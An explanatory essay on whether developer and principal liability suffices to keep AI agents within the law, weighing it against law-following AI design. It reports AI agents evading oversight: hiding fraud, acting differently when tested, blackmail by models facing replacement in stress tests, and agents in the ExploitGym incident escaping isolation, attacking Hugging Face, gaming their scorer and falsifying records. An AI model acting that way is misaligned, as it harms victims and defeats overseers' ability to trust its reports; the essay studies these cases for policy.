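# Is liability for developers and principals enough? The case for law-following AI agents

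## How liability would govern AI agents, and the case for relying on it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through a computer, such as sending emails, opening accounts, running software or moving money. People do many things at a computer that are crimes or torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue), and an agent can do them too. An agent owns nothing and has no body to jail, so courts and prosecutors hold the people and companies behind it liable, which means that they pay for the wrong or are punished for it. Legal scholars disagree about whether this is enough to keep AI agents within the law.

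In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) describes a case in which it is hard to say who is liable for an agent's fraud. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so that even a careful user would not notice. The user never mentioned fraud, and the company that trained the model has never heard of the victims.

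An agent's principal is the person or body for whom it acts, a term taken from agency law. The developer who trains the model, the deployer who offers it in a service and the user who gives it instructions may all be principals. A law-following AI (LFAI) is an agent designed to serve its principal but to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. The term comes from O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They also use it for their proposal that the law should require such design in high-stakes settings. They offer the proposal as a complement to liability, most useful where liability is a weak safeguard. The strength of that safeguard depends first on whether a victim can hold a human or a company liable at all.

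### Four routes to a human or a company

A victim would ordinarily sue for negligence, which requires proving that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the loss. The claim against Weil's user probably fails at the second step, since reasonable care would neither have prevented the phishing nor revealed it. To succeed against the developer, the victim has to name a specific precaution that the developer left out and that would have stopped this fraud, which may be impossible. Weil also expects courts to keep the inquiry narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. A court would likewise ask whether an AI company had used the well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should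 have built such a system, given how little those techniques can guarantee.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, identifies foreseeability and causation as the main problems. A machine that learns can adopt methods that its designers never chose, and the harm may result more from something in its surroundings than from anyone's carelessness. Foreseeability is probably less of a problem now. Negligence law generally asks whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact course, and a developer whose agents have deceived people in testing can hardly claim that it could not foresee one deceiving people when a customer uses it. Finding the careless act is still hard. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, describes the case of Wanda Holbrook, a car-plant worker killed in 2015 by an assembly robot that had bypassed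 safety protocols. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not argue directly that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier negligent act that led to her death. One company won without a trial, and the family was still waiting for an outcome when Diamantis wrote.

Under product liability, the victim can in principle show that the product was defective instead of proving carelessness. But for design defects, many American courts require a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm, which brings back the difficulty of proving carelessness. A phishing agent's behavior comes from training, not a broken part, and Weil (2024) observes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody knows how to build AI systems that stay reliable at arbitrarily high levels of capability. A victim may therefore struggle to identify a safer design.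 American product liability is also better suited to physical injury and property damage than to money stolen from a bank account, since it mostly leaves purely financial loss to other doctrines.

The European Union is expanding product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not purely economic loss, so it would exclude most of what Weil's phishing victims lost. A companion proposal of 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary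 negligence claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Vicarious liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. In its main form, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. If courts extended this to AI agents, victims would no longer have to find a careless human. But O'Keefe and colleagues note in a footnote that respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a tort, so a court would first have to find the agent's own conduct tortious. This would be difficult for fraud, which requires the deceiver to know that the statement is false and intend the victim to rely on it. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that present AI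 agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and warn that rules that require intention might therefore work as an immunity.

There are ways around this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end, which an AI system can have. Huberman would have the law treat autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", capable of torts without being legal persons. Weil helped to design a third approach, Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, proposed in 2025. If a judge or jury would infer a guilty state of mind from a human's conduct, they would presume the same of an AI system that acted that way. The defendant could try to rebut the presumption. This seems the most promising of the three, because courts already infer human intentions from conduct and would not have to settle questions about machines' minds.

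Even then, it may be unclear whose employee the agent is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists four parties who steer an agent's behavior: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and sets its system instructions, the developer who adds further prompts and tools, and the user. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals, and proposes reworking that law instead of abandoning it.

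Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would identify an AI agent's principal by who controlled it. A court would decide case by case, looking at who was involved, who supervised and monitored the agent, and who could direct it. In Lior's example, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping mall's parking lot. The mall is the principal because it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it from afar. If the designer already knew of the malfunction and had failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. Where there are several principals, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any of them.

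The control test does not determine in advance who would be liable in Weil's case, because the user set the goal and could have watched more closely, while the developer shaped how the agent would pursue it. Senate Bill 358 settles the question by making the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. This gives victims a defendant who probably has money, but the developer may have to pay even if it took every precaution anyone knew how to take.

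Criminal liability is the hardest of the four to establish. Most crimes require both an act and a culpable state of mind, and Weil's user only gave a lawful instruction. (A user who hints at fraud, or notices it and lets it continue, is in a different position.) A corporation can commit crimes, but under respondeat superior, as Diamantis describes it, courts attribute to the corporation what its employees think and do. If no employee knew about the phishing, a prosecutor has no guilty mind to attribute to the corporation. In 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a human monitor was behind the wheel, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

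Diamantis has proposed fixes for this in several articles. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, would count the algorithms a company relies on as part of the corporate mind. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a corporation that substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it should be liable for its civil and criminal harms as if the algorithm were a human employee. These remain proposals, and American tort law, as Weil describes it in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), still requires the victim of an AI system to prove negligence.

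### Why some scholars would rely on liability

Despite these difficulties, Weil puts liability at the center of AI governance (a 2025 working paper is subtitled *Liability as the Indispensable Core*), arguing that the doctrines can be fixed and that the underlying mechanism is the right one. Training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for people who had no say in the matter. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook response is to make whoever creates the risk bear its cost. A tax works for carbon dioxide because the harm per ton is fairly well understood, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, since no one can say beforehand how much a given decision by an AI company adds to the total risk, but when harm occurs, people will often be able to trace it to a particular system and its makers.

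Liability also requires less agreement beforehand about how dangerous AI is. Ex ante rules set conditions before anything has gone wrong, while ex post rules penalize or compensate afterwards. A regulator who writes ex ante rules must judge how dangerous AI is, which experts strongly disagree about, and must keep the rules current for a technology that the companies understand better. Ex post rules leave the forecasting to the companies, which have their own money at stake and have reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Weil says that only strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, gives companies a reason to look for new precautions, because under negligence a company that has adopted the standard practices gains little by going further.

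Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan (later a co-author of *Law-Following AI*) and Markus Anderljung, who gave tort law an important but subsidiary role and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil answers that a developer who must pay for harm will hold back only those systems whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI also brings benefits that its developers cannot capture, governments can subsidize those directly, which is better targeted than excusing developers from liability for accidents. This is persuasive, but it assumes that courts can put roughly the right price on harm, which is hardest to do for the largest harms.

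Lior argues for holding the principal strictly liable because the victim of an AI agent usually can't take precautions against it and the agent can't pay, while the principal can choose the agent, train it, monitor it and insure against what it does. Strict liability also affects how much the principal uses the agent, which negligence largely does not. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing in negligence whether it runs ten agents or ten million, but under strict liability each additional agent adds to what it can expect to pay. Strict liability also compensates victims, which Lior treats as a main purpose of the doctrine. Rules about the design of agents can't replace that compensation, because an agent may harm someone in spite of its design, and someone must then bear the loss.

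Diamantis argues that corporations are liable for their employees because they direct them and profit from their work, and that both reasons apply to the algorithms that now do that work. Diamantis also warns that if a company is liable when a human employee breaks the law but not when an algorithm does the same, it has a reason to automate even where automation would not otherwise be profitable or good for anyone. But Diamantis is less sure than Weil that the law has the right tool yet. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should meet, finds that most of the available models fail them, and hopes that the failures will point to a better one.

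### When liability deters

Suppose that a principal can gain G by breaking the law, that p is the probability of being held liable, and that D is the amount the principal would then pay. The expected liability is p × D. A principal who cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, complies when

p × D > G.

If breaking the law would gain $1 million and carries a 50% probability of owing $5 million in damages, the expected liability is $2.5 million, so complying is more profitable. With the same gain and damages, this holds as long as the probability is above 20%.

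This describes a principal who is considering a violation, which neither Weil's user nor the developer was doing. The developer decides how much to spend on making such violations unlikely, and a similar condition applies. A precaution is worth its cost C when the reduction in the chance of harm, multiplied by p × D, exceeds C. Suppose a round of testing costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a fraud like the one above from 10% to 4%. If p is 50% and D is $5 million, the testing saves the developer 0.06 × $2.5 million, or $150,000, so a sensible developer pays for it. If p is 25%, the saving is only $75,000 and the developer skips it. The doctrinal difficulties matter here too, because p falls when a victim cannot prove negligence or identify the principal, just as it does when the victim never discovers the fraud.

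The standard remedy for a low p is to multiply the damages. At a p of 10%, the first principal expects to pay $500,000 for a gain of $1 million, and so still profits from the violation. Damages above G/p, here $10 million, would restore the deterrent. The usual textbook formula instead divides the victims' loss by p. If their loss is $5 million and one violation in ten leads to a judgment, damages of $50 million make the average payment equal to the average loss. American antitrust law already does something similar by trebling damages, which is enough to offset a p of one third but no lower.

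Weil's best-known proposal applies similar reasoning to catastrophes, for which a court could never collect damages because the defendant would be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. The defendant would instead pay for the risk of catastrophe in near misses, when its system causes a smaller harm. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into a clinical trial, in which each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this would give each a further $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond those that compensate the victim.

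The punitive award here is 200 times the compensatory one, and two doctrines could block it. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs will seldom be able to prove against an AI developer. Courts are also wary of punitive awards that are many times the compensation; in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards beyond a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil points out that some precedents allow higher ratios, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement; they cannot, however, remove the constitutional limit. The method also depends on near misses occurring. Weil concedes that developers and their insurers may rationally go on taking too much risk if they are confident that a dangerous system will cause no smaller incident before a large disaster.

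## The argument that AI agents should themselves be bound by law

These calculations treat p, the probability of being held liable, as fixed, but a capable agent could lower it on its principal's behalf. This is the first of four arguments in Cullen O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), a forum post against relying on vicarious liability to keep AI agents within the law. O'Keefe concluded that such liability would be either ineffective or inferior to requiring the agents themselves to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), on which O'Keefe was lead author, takes the weaker position that law-following design complements liability.

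### Four reasons not to rely on the principal

A human employee who considers committing a tort for an employer's benefit must weigh their own liability as well as the employer's, while an AI agent has only its principal's liability to weigh. O'Keefe supposes that the agent is trying to benefit its principal and therefore treats that liability as a cost. The agent can avoid the cost by complying with the law, or by breaking it in a way that nobody detects or traces back to the principal. O'Keefe expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to choose evasion often, perhaps usually, when complying would hinder it from helping the principal.

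The principal in the earlier example could gain $1 million from a violation and would owe $5 million in damages, so complying was the better choice when p was 50%. If the agent can cut p to 5% by hiding the violation, the expected liability falls from $2.5 million to $250,000 and the violation becomes profitable. Damages above $20 million (the gain divided by the new p) would restore the deterrent, but they would also make hiding more valuable. Cutting p from 50% to 5% saves the principal $2.25 million when damages are $5 million, and $9 million when they are $20 million. If the agent then finds a way to cut p to 1%, damages would have to exceed $100 million. A legislature could punish concealment separately, but the principal would pay that penalty only if someone discovered the concealment.

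O'Keefe's second argument is that the law is unsettled. Scholars disagree about which harms by AI agents a court could attribute to a principal, which lowers p even when the agent hides nothing. This argument seems the least durable of the four, since a legislature could settle the question by statute, as the Rhode Island bill tries to do.

The third is that an agent constrained only through its principal is less constrained than a human in the same job. Under most forms of vicarious liability, the employee remains personally liable alongside the employer. A human bookkeeper could go to prison for falsifying accounts at an employer's request, and so has a reason to refuse regardless of what the employer stands to gain. An AI bookkeeper has no such reason. O'Keefe and colleagues add that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own obligation to obey the law, which stops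 principals from profiting by shifting harm onto other people. Without that obligation, only the principal's liability deters such harm.

O'Keefe finds the last argument the most decisive. Even if lawyers work out a theory of vicarious liability for AI agents, an agent that weighs its principal's expected liability must first judge whether its own conduct would be unlawful, then estimate how likely the principal is to be held liable and for how much. But an agent that can judge whether an act is unlawful can decline to do it. O'Keefe considers this strictly better than estimating the liability, because it is simpler and removes the reward for evasion. Hiding a violation can lower the chance that the principal pays for it, but the act is still illegal, so an agent that considers only legality reaches the same decision whatever that chance is.

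This argument works well against vicarious liability, which depends on the agent having done something wrongful, but less well against the strict liability that Weil favors. Under strict liability, an agent can estimate the damages by predicting the harm, without determining whether the act is legal. Even if direct constraint controls an agent's behavior better than liability does, victims would still need liability for compensation.

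It is also unclear what "illegal" means for an AI agent. Existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, because no law yet applies to them. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. In the meantime, they ask whether a human who acted similarly would probably be breaking the law. This seems a workable test for most of the crimes and torts that matter here.

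### The AI henchman and the bad man

The 2025 article uses the name "AI henchman" for the kind of agent O'Keefe had worried about in 2022. It is loyal to its principal and cares about the law only because breaking it can harm the principal. It will avoid many violations to keep its principal out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit. The henchman may have reason to avoid torts even if courts never adopt respondeat superior for AI, since the principal could still face a negligence suit or a damaged reputation. But it will break the law when doing so serves the principal's interests, all things considered.

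Such an agent could be a better accomplice than a human. It has no selfish reason to testify against its principal for a lighter sentence, and it lacks the impulsiveness that gets many human criminals caught. It might also conceal its lawbreaking from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but that many would not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. Every constraint that makes an agent follow the law can hinder it, from the principal's point of view, in pursuing the principal's goals. So they predict a healthy demand for henchmen unless the law discourages it. They do not claim that lawbreaking will increase overall, which would depend on how developers and governments respond.

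O'Keefe and colleagues liken the henchman to the "bad man" of Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences of breaking it. On a common reading, the bad man obeys when the expected cost of a violation exceeds the benefit, which is the condition for deterrence set out earlier. The philosopher David Luban distinguishes him from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs the attempt to collect. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that on this reading their henchman is closer to the very bad man. The difference matters because liability can work well on someone who weighs the expected cost honestly and pays after losing, but it works much less well on someone who can lower that cost by obstructing enforcement.

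H.L.A. Hart described an alternative, the "internal point of view" on law. People who take it use legal rules to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's, even if they don't think the rules are morally right. Whether an AI system could have such an attitude is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues' argument requires only that an agent act as someone with that attitude would. Designers can try to give AI agents a better attitude than the bad man's, whereas a government has to take its citizens' attitudes to the law more or less as it finds them.

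Alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably respect the constraints people set for them, would not necessarily produce agents that follow the law. Its most basic goal is an intent-aligned agent, one that reliably does what its principal intends. If the principal intends something illegal, or does not care how the job gets done, such an agent will act as a henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even a court order requiring the principal to rein in the agent may not help. Unless the agent is designed to respect such orders, it will look for a way to keep benefiting the principal without exposing them to punishment for contempt. People charged with contempt can ordinarily defend themselves by proving that they were unable to comply. So a principal could pass on the court's instruction, and an agent that acts on what the principal really wants could ignore it, leaving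 the principal with that defense.

An upright principal, by contrast, wants the agent to obey the law, but an agent that is not reliably aligned with that wish may break the law anyway. Weil's phishing case could involve either kind of principal, depending on whether the user would have objected to the fraud. If the user would have objected, the case is an example of what Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) calls the responsibility gap, in which the system behaves much more culpably than its principal and holding the principal fully responsible would be unjust.

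O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they are open to letting an agent sometimes do something that may turn out to be illegal. Such an agent has to estimate the chance that an act is illegal. Roughly, it predicts what a court would decide if it knew all the facts, so it still gains nothing by evasion. A henchman also predicts how many of the facts the court will learn.

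### Would accountable owners be enough?

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, put a strong objection to O'Keefe in an online forum exchange. Shah assumed that researchers had solved alignment, so that an agent does what its owner wants. If the law holds the owner accountable for the agent's actions, the owner will not want it to break the law, so it won't. Criminals would have powerful AI systems, but so would the police, who could use them to infer motives and detect bad behavior better than humans can. Shah agreed that a guarantee of law-following would be better than enforcement, all else being equal. But Shah had no idea how to program such a guarantee, thought most programmers would say the same, and expected enforcement to provide most of the benefit.

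O'Keefe replied that accountability for the owner also gives the agent a reason to obscure its actions and intentions. Human agents sometimes do this too, but they are themselves liable for breaking the law, which gives them an independent reason not to. If enforcement is good enough to catch such agents, the police must have systems that can examine what an agent did, and perhaps its "mental" state, and judge whether it was legal. O'Keefe saw no reason to build that ability into the police's AI and leave it out of the agent. Building it into the agent would avoid an arms race between the two and give a clearer view of the agent's state of mind.

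Shah accepted that constraining the agent would be better if it could be done for every agent. But someone whose chauffeur refuses to exceed the speed limit, in a country where the police tolerate a little speeding, can fire the chauffeur and hire another. This seems right, and it means that direct constraint still requires enforcement, because somebody has to stop principals from switching to henchmen. The two sides mainly disagree about how well AI-equipped police would do against AI-equipped lawbreakers. In the worked example, with damages of $5 million, Shah's solution succeeds as long as p stays above 20%. Nobody knows whether it would, and the answer probably varies a lot between kinds of violation.

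A related objection is that laws can only worsen the behavior of an AI system whose goals already match human wellbeing closely. A commenter raised it on *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in O'Keefe's series. One reply was that the system may be mistaken about what people want, and people can then change the law. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argued that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate constraint than values a company has picked, and that courts can settle what the law means.

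### Can developers train agents to follow the law?

Shah's objection assumes that alignment works. The more serious worry about O'Keefe's fourth argument is that alignment may fail. An AI agent may be able to judge whether an act is legal without being disposed to act on that judgment.

AI models are quickly getting better at legal reasoning. According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while o3, a later OpenAI model, has received several A+s. Models also refuse many plainly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best refused more than 98%. But the prompts were blatant, and refusing a blatant request is easier than noticing, halfway through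 a long task, that the next step would be a crime.

Developers have written rules about illegal activity for their models. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), its public description of how its models should behave, told them not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It wants models to serve what people value within firm boundaries. Such a model would resemble an LFAI in being a loyal agent with limits, but the limits would come from OpenAI rather than from the law. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, and tells Claude not to help businesses act illegally against their own users. Neither approach amounts to the general disposition to obey the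 law that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. Written rules are also only evidence of what a company wants from its models, and the models may have learned something else.

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that agents may learn to simulate obedience. A model that can tell when someone is evaluating it could behave lawfully during the evaluation and differently afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". In the worked example, such an agent's decision would again depend on p, because it obeys when somebody is likely to be watching. It would still be a henchman, even though it had passed the test for law-following.

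The evidence for this is suggestive. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2025 study in which five of 25 models behaved measurably differently depending on whether they judged that they were being tested or in real use. The other main evidence comes from stress tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 on 16 leading models, in simulated companies where the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals and the company's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the act was wrong and then did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it. The scenarios were contrived to put models under pressure, and developers have since replaced these models with newer ones. Still, the results count against the idea that telling an agent to follow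 the law is enough to make it do so.

Hernandez Delgado also doubts that law is an easier target for alignment than human values. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires much of the moral and social judgment that law was supposed to make unnecessary. This objection is fair, but it may have less force for the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues care about most. These include laws against murder, theft and fraud, where the letter and the spirit seldom differ.

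O'Keefe and colleagues concede the central point, that even the best current alignment techniques provide no strong guarantee that advanced agents trained with them will be aligned. In May 2026 Lawfare still described intent-alignment as an unsolved problem. This undercuts the 2022 claim that constraining agents directly is strictly better than liability, since that claim assumes an agent that really does follow the law. Relying on liability has a similar weakness, because an agent that takes account of its principal's liability must reliably care about its principal's interests, and nobody can guarantee that either. Liability can still influence the humans, who can test their agents, watch them and decline to deploy them. Hernandez Delgado proposes keeping the legal framework and adding tests of whether lawful behavior persists under pressure, training that makes lawfulness part of how a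 model represents itself, and monitoring after release. On this view, the agent to aim for is like a professional who generally obeys the law but sometimes breaks it, and who works under a system that expects this.

Even an agent sincerely disposed to obey the law can be wrong about the facts. Breaking into a computer, for example, is generally a crime unless the owner has agreed to it. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but has mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The agent could know the law perfectly and still break into a real company's systems. A law-following agent would therefore have to be careful about such facts as well as about the law, and such a lapse would be little evidence of whether it would break the law deliberately.

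An agent's belief that it is in a simulation could also mislead testers about how it will behave outside one. Hernandez Delgado worries about models that behave better when they think they are being tested, but an agent that believes it is in a simulation might also behave worse, because it has reason to think that nobody can get hurt.

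## Private principals: hidden violations, proof and unpaid damages

O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that liability alone would keep companies and individuals from using lawless agents. Violations may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and a company that loses in court may be unable to pay. In 2025 these were mostly predictions. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computer systems, which provides some evidence about detection and causation.

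### Detection and proof

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages in a shared software repository. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

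Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events and tried to analyze them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

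AI-assisted detection therefore worked, as Shah had predicted, but Hugging Face still did not know whom to sue. For those five days, p, the probability of being held liable, depended largely on whether OpenAI would recognize the agents as its own and admit it. It is unclear who noticed what first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that OpenAI detected the unexpected behavior and investigated. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed the behavior without knowing that it had led to the attack.

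Once OpenAI had identified itself, the authorities acted fairly quickly. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. Its complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers harm to the community at large. Both theories let the state focus on OpenAI's own decisions. The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. The court may therefore never have to decide whether an AI agent can commit a tort.

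California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The suit is only weeks old, and its claims are still allegations.

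The state also depends on OpenAI for much of its evidence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. METR had much better access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. But there was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record to make it appear that it had run a different command. These falsifications were small and meant for the scoring program, not a court, but the agents had learned to alter the record that a court would most obviously use as evidence of what they did.

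An AI agent is in one respect easier to prosecute than a person, because it may leave a record of its reasoning, which human conspirators seldom do. Some of these agents recorded that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

Causation was simple because every agent belonged to OpenAI. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the message board, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. If the agents had belonged to different customers, causation would have been much harder to establish, because a court would have had to decide whose agent planned the attack, whose carried it out and whose only answered a question.

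The attack is a poor guide to p for most principals. OpenAI is a large company with records of what its agents did, and it had reasons to come forward. An anonymous user who runs a downloaded model on rented computers may keep no records and has every reason to stay silent. The attack was also discovered, and nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. Finally, O'Keefe expects a capable henchman to try to protect its principal from liability, and these agents weren't trying to do that for OpenAI.

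Supporters of liability can answer that p depends partly on policy. Governments could require companies to keep records and report incidents, or require agents to carry identification. O'Keefe and colleagues mention such IDs as a way for one agent to check that another is law-following, but an ID could also name the principal. These measures would help, but they are ex ante rules, so liability would be working because regulation had made the violations visible.

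### When the defendant cannot pay

A victim who finds and sues the right defendant may still collect very little. In *The Judgment-Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. They take too little care because they can't lose more than they own. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because someone who takes reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, so taking care may be worth the cost even for someone with limited assets. This is a problem for Weil and Lior, who favor strict liability.

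In the earlier example, a principal could gain $1 million by breaking the law, and the agent had cut p to 5% by hiding the violation. If the principal's assets, including the gain, total $3 million, the expected liability cannot exceed 5% of that, or $150,000, whatever the court awards. Damages above $20 million would have deterred a principal able to pay them, but this one would go bankrupt before paying them in full.

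The limit matters even when nobody hides anything. If a principal can lose only $3 million, complying is more profitable only when p is above one third, instead of 20%. A small developer also has less reason to test its agents. When p was 50%, the $100,000 round of testing saved a developer $150,000 in expected damages. If the developer can pay only $3 million of the $5 million, the saving falls to $90,000, which is less than the testing costs.

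Some defendants are too poor to pay damages, and others can keep their assets where creditors cannot reach them. Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that American businesses could increasingly escape judgments in this second way. A company can pledge its property to a lender who gets paid first, or put the risky activity in one subsidiary and the valuable assets in another. The classic example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a New York taxi business had divided its cabs among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A business could divide its AI agents among shell companies in the same way, and could use the agents to do much of the paperwork.

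LoPucki's prediction was probably too strong for large companies. James J. White replied in 1998 that the accounts of public companies showed little sign of it. A company that wants customers, investors and ordinary loans usually can't avoid holding assets. The risk of unpaid damages seems greatest with small deployers and individuals, who are also the hardest to identify.

Weil has two replies to the problem of unpaid damages. The first is to award punitive damages for near misses, which makes a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it is still solvent. This makes sense for a company worth billions, but the award in Weil's clinical trial example is about $2 billion, which would bankrupt a start-up over a near miss. The second is compulsory insurance, which requires a developer to find an insurer willing to cover the harm before it deploys a dangerous system. This deals with Shavell's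 problem more directly, provided that the required cover is large enough, unlike that of New York's taxis, which was less than a serious injury could cost.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest another remedy that depends less on the principal's wealth. The law could let people cancel disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman induced them to sign. This takes away the principal's gain instead of adding to the damages, but it doesn't help the victim of a break-in.

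### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims get paid, but it would make agents safer only if insurers could tell which agents had been tested. Suppose the law requires the small developer to carry $5 million of cover. Without testing, there is a 10% chance of fraud and a 50% chance that the developer has to pay for it, so the insurer expects to pay out $250,000. With testing, it expects to pay out $100,000. If the insurer can verify the testing and lowers the premium by the difference, the developer saves $150,000 by spending $100,000 on testing, so it tests. If the insurer can't verify the testing, it charges the same premium either way, and developers have no reason to test.

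In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will know enough, based on the history of insurance against hacking and data breaches. As Lawfare summarizes it, liability makes insured companies behave more safely only if insurers price the risk accurately or help reduce it, for example by advising their customers. Cybersecurity insurers tried this but seem not to have improved security practices much.

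An earlier study by the same two authors with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), explains part of the difficulty. They interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. After a breach, lawyers often took charge of the investigation. To keep the findings out of later lawsuits, they discouraged investigators from writing reports and limited who could see them. On this account, the threat of liability made it harder for insurers to learn which precautions would have prevented the breach, information they needed to make liability work.

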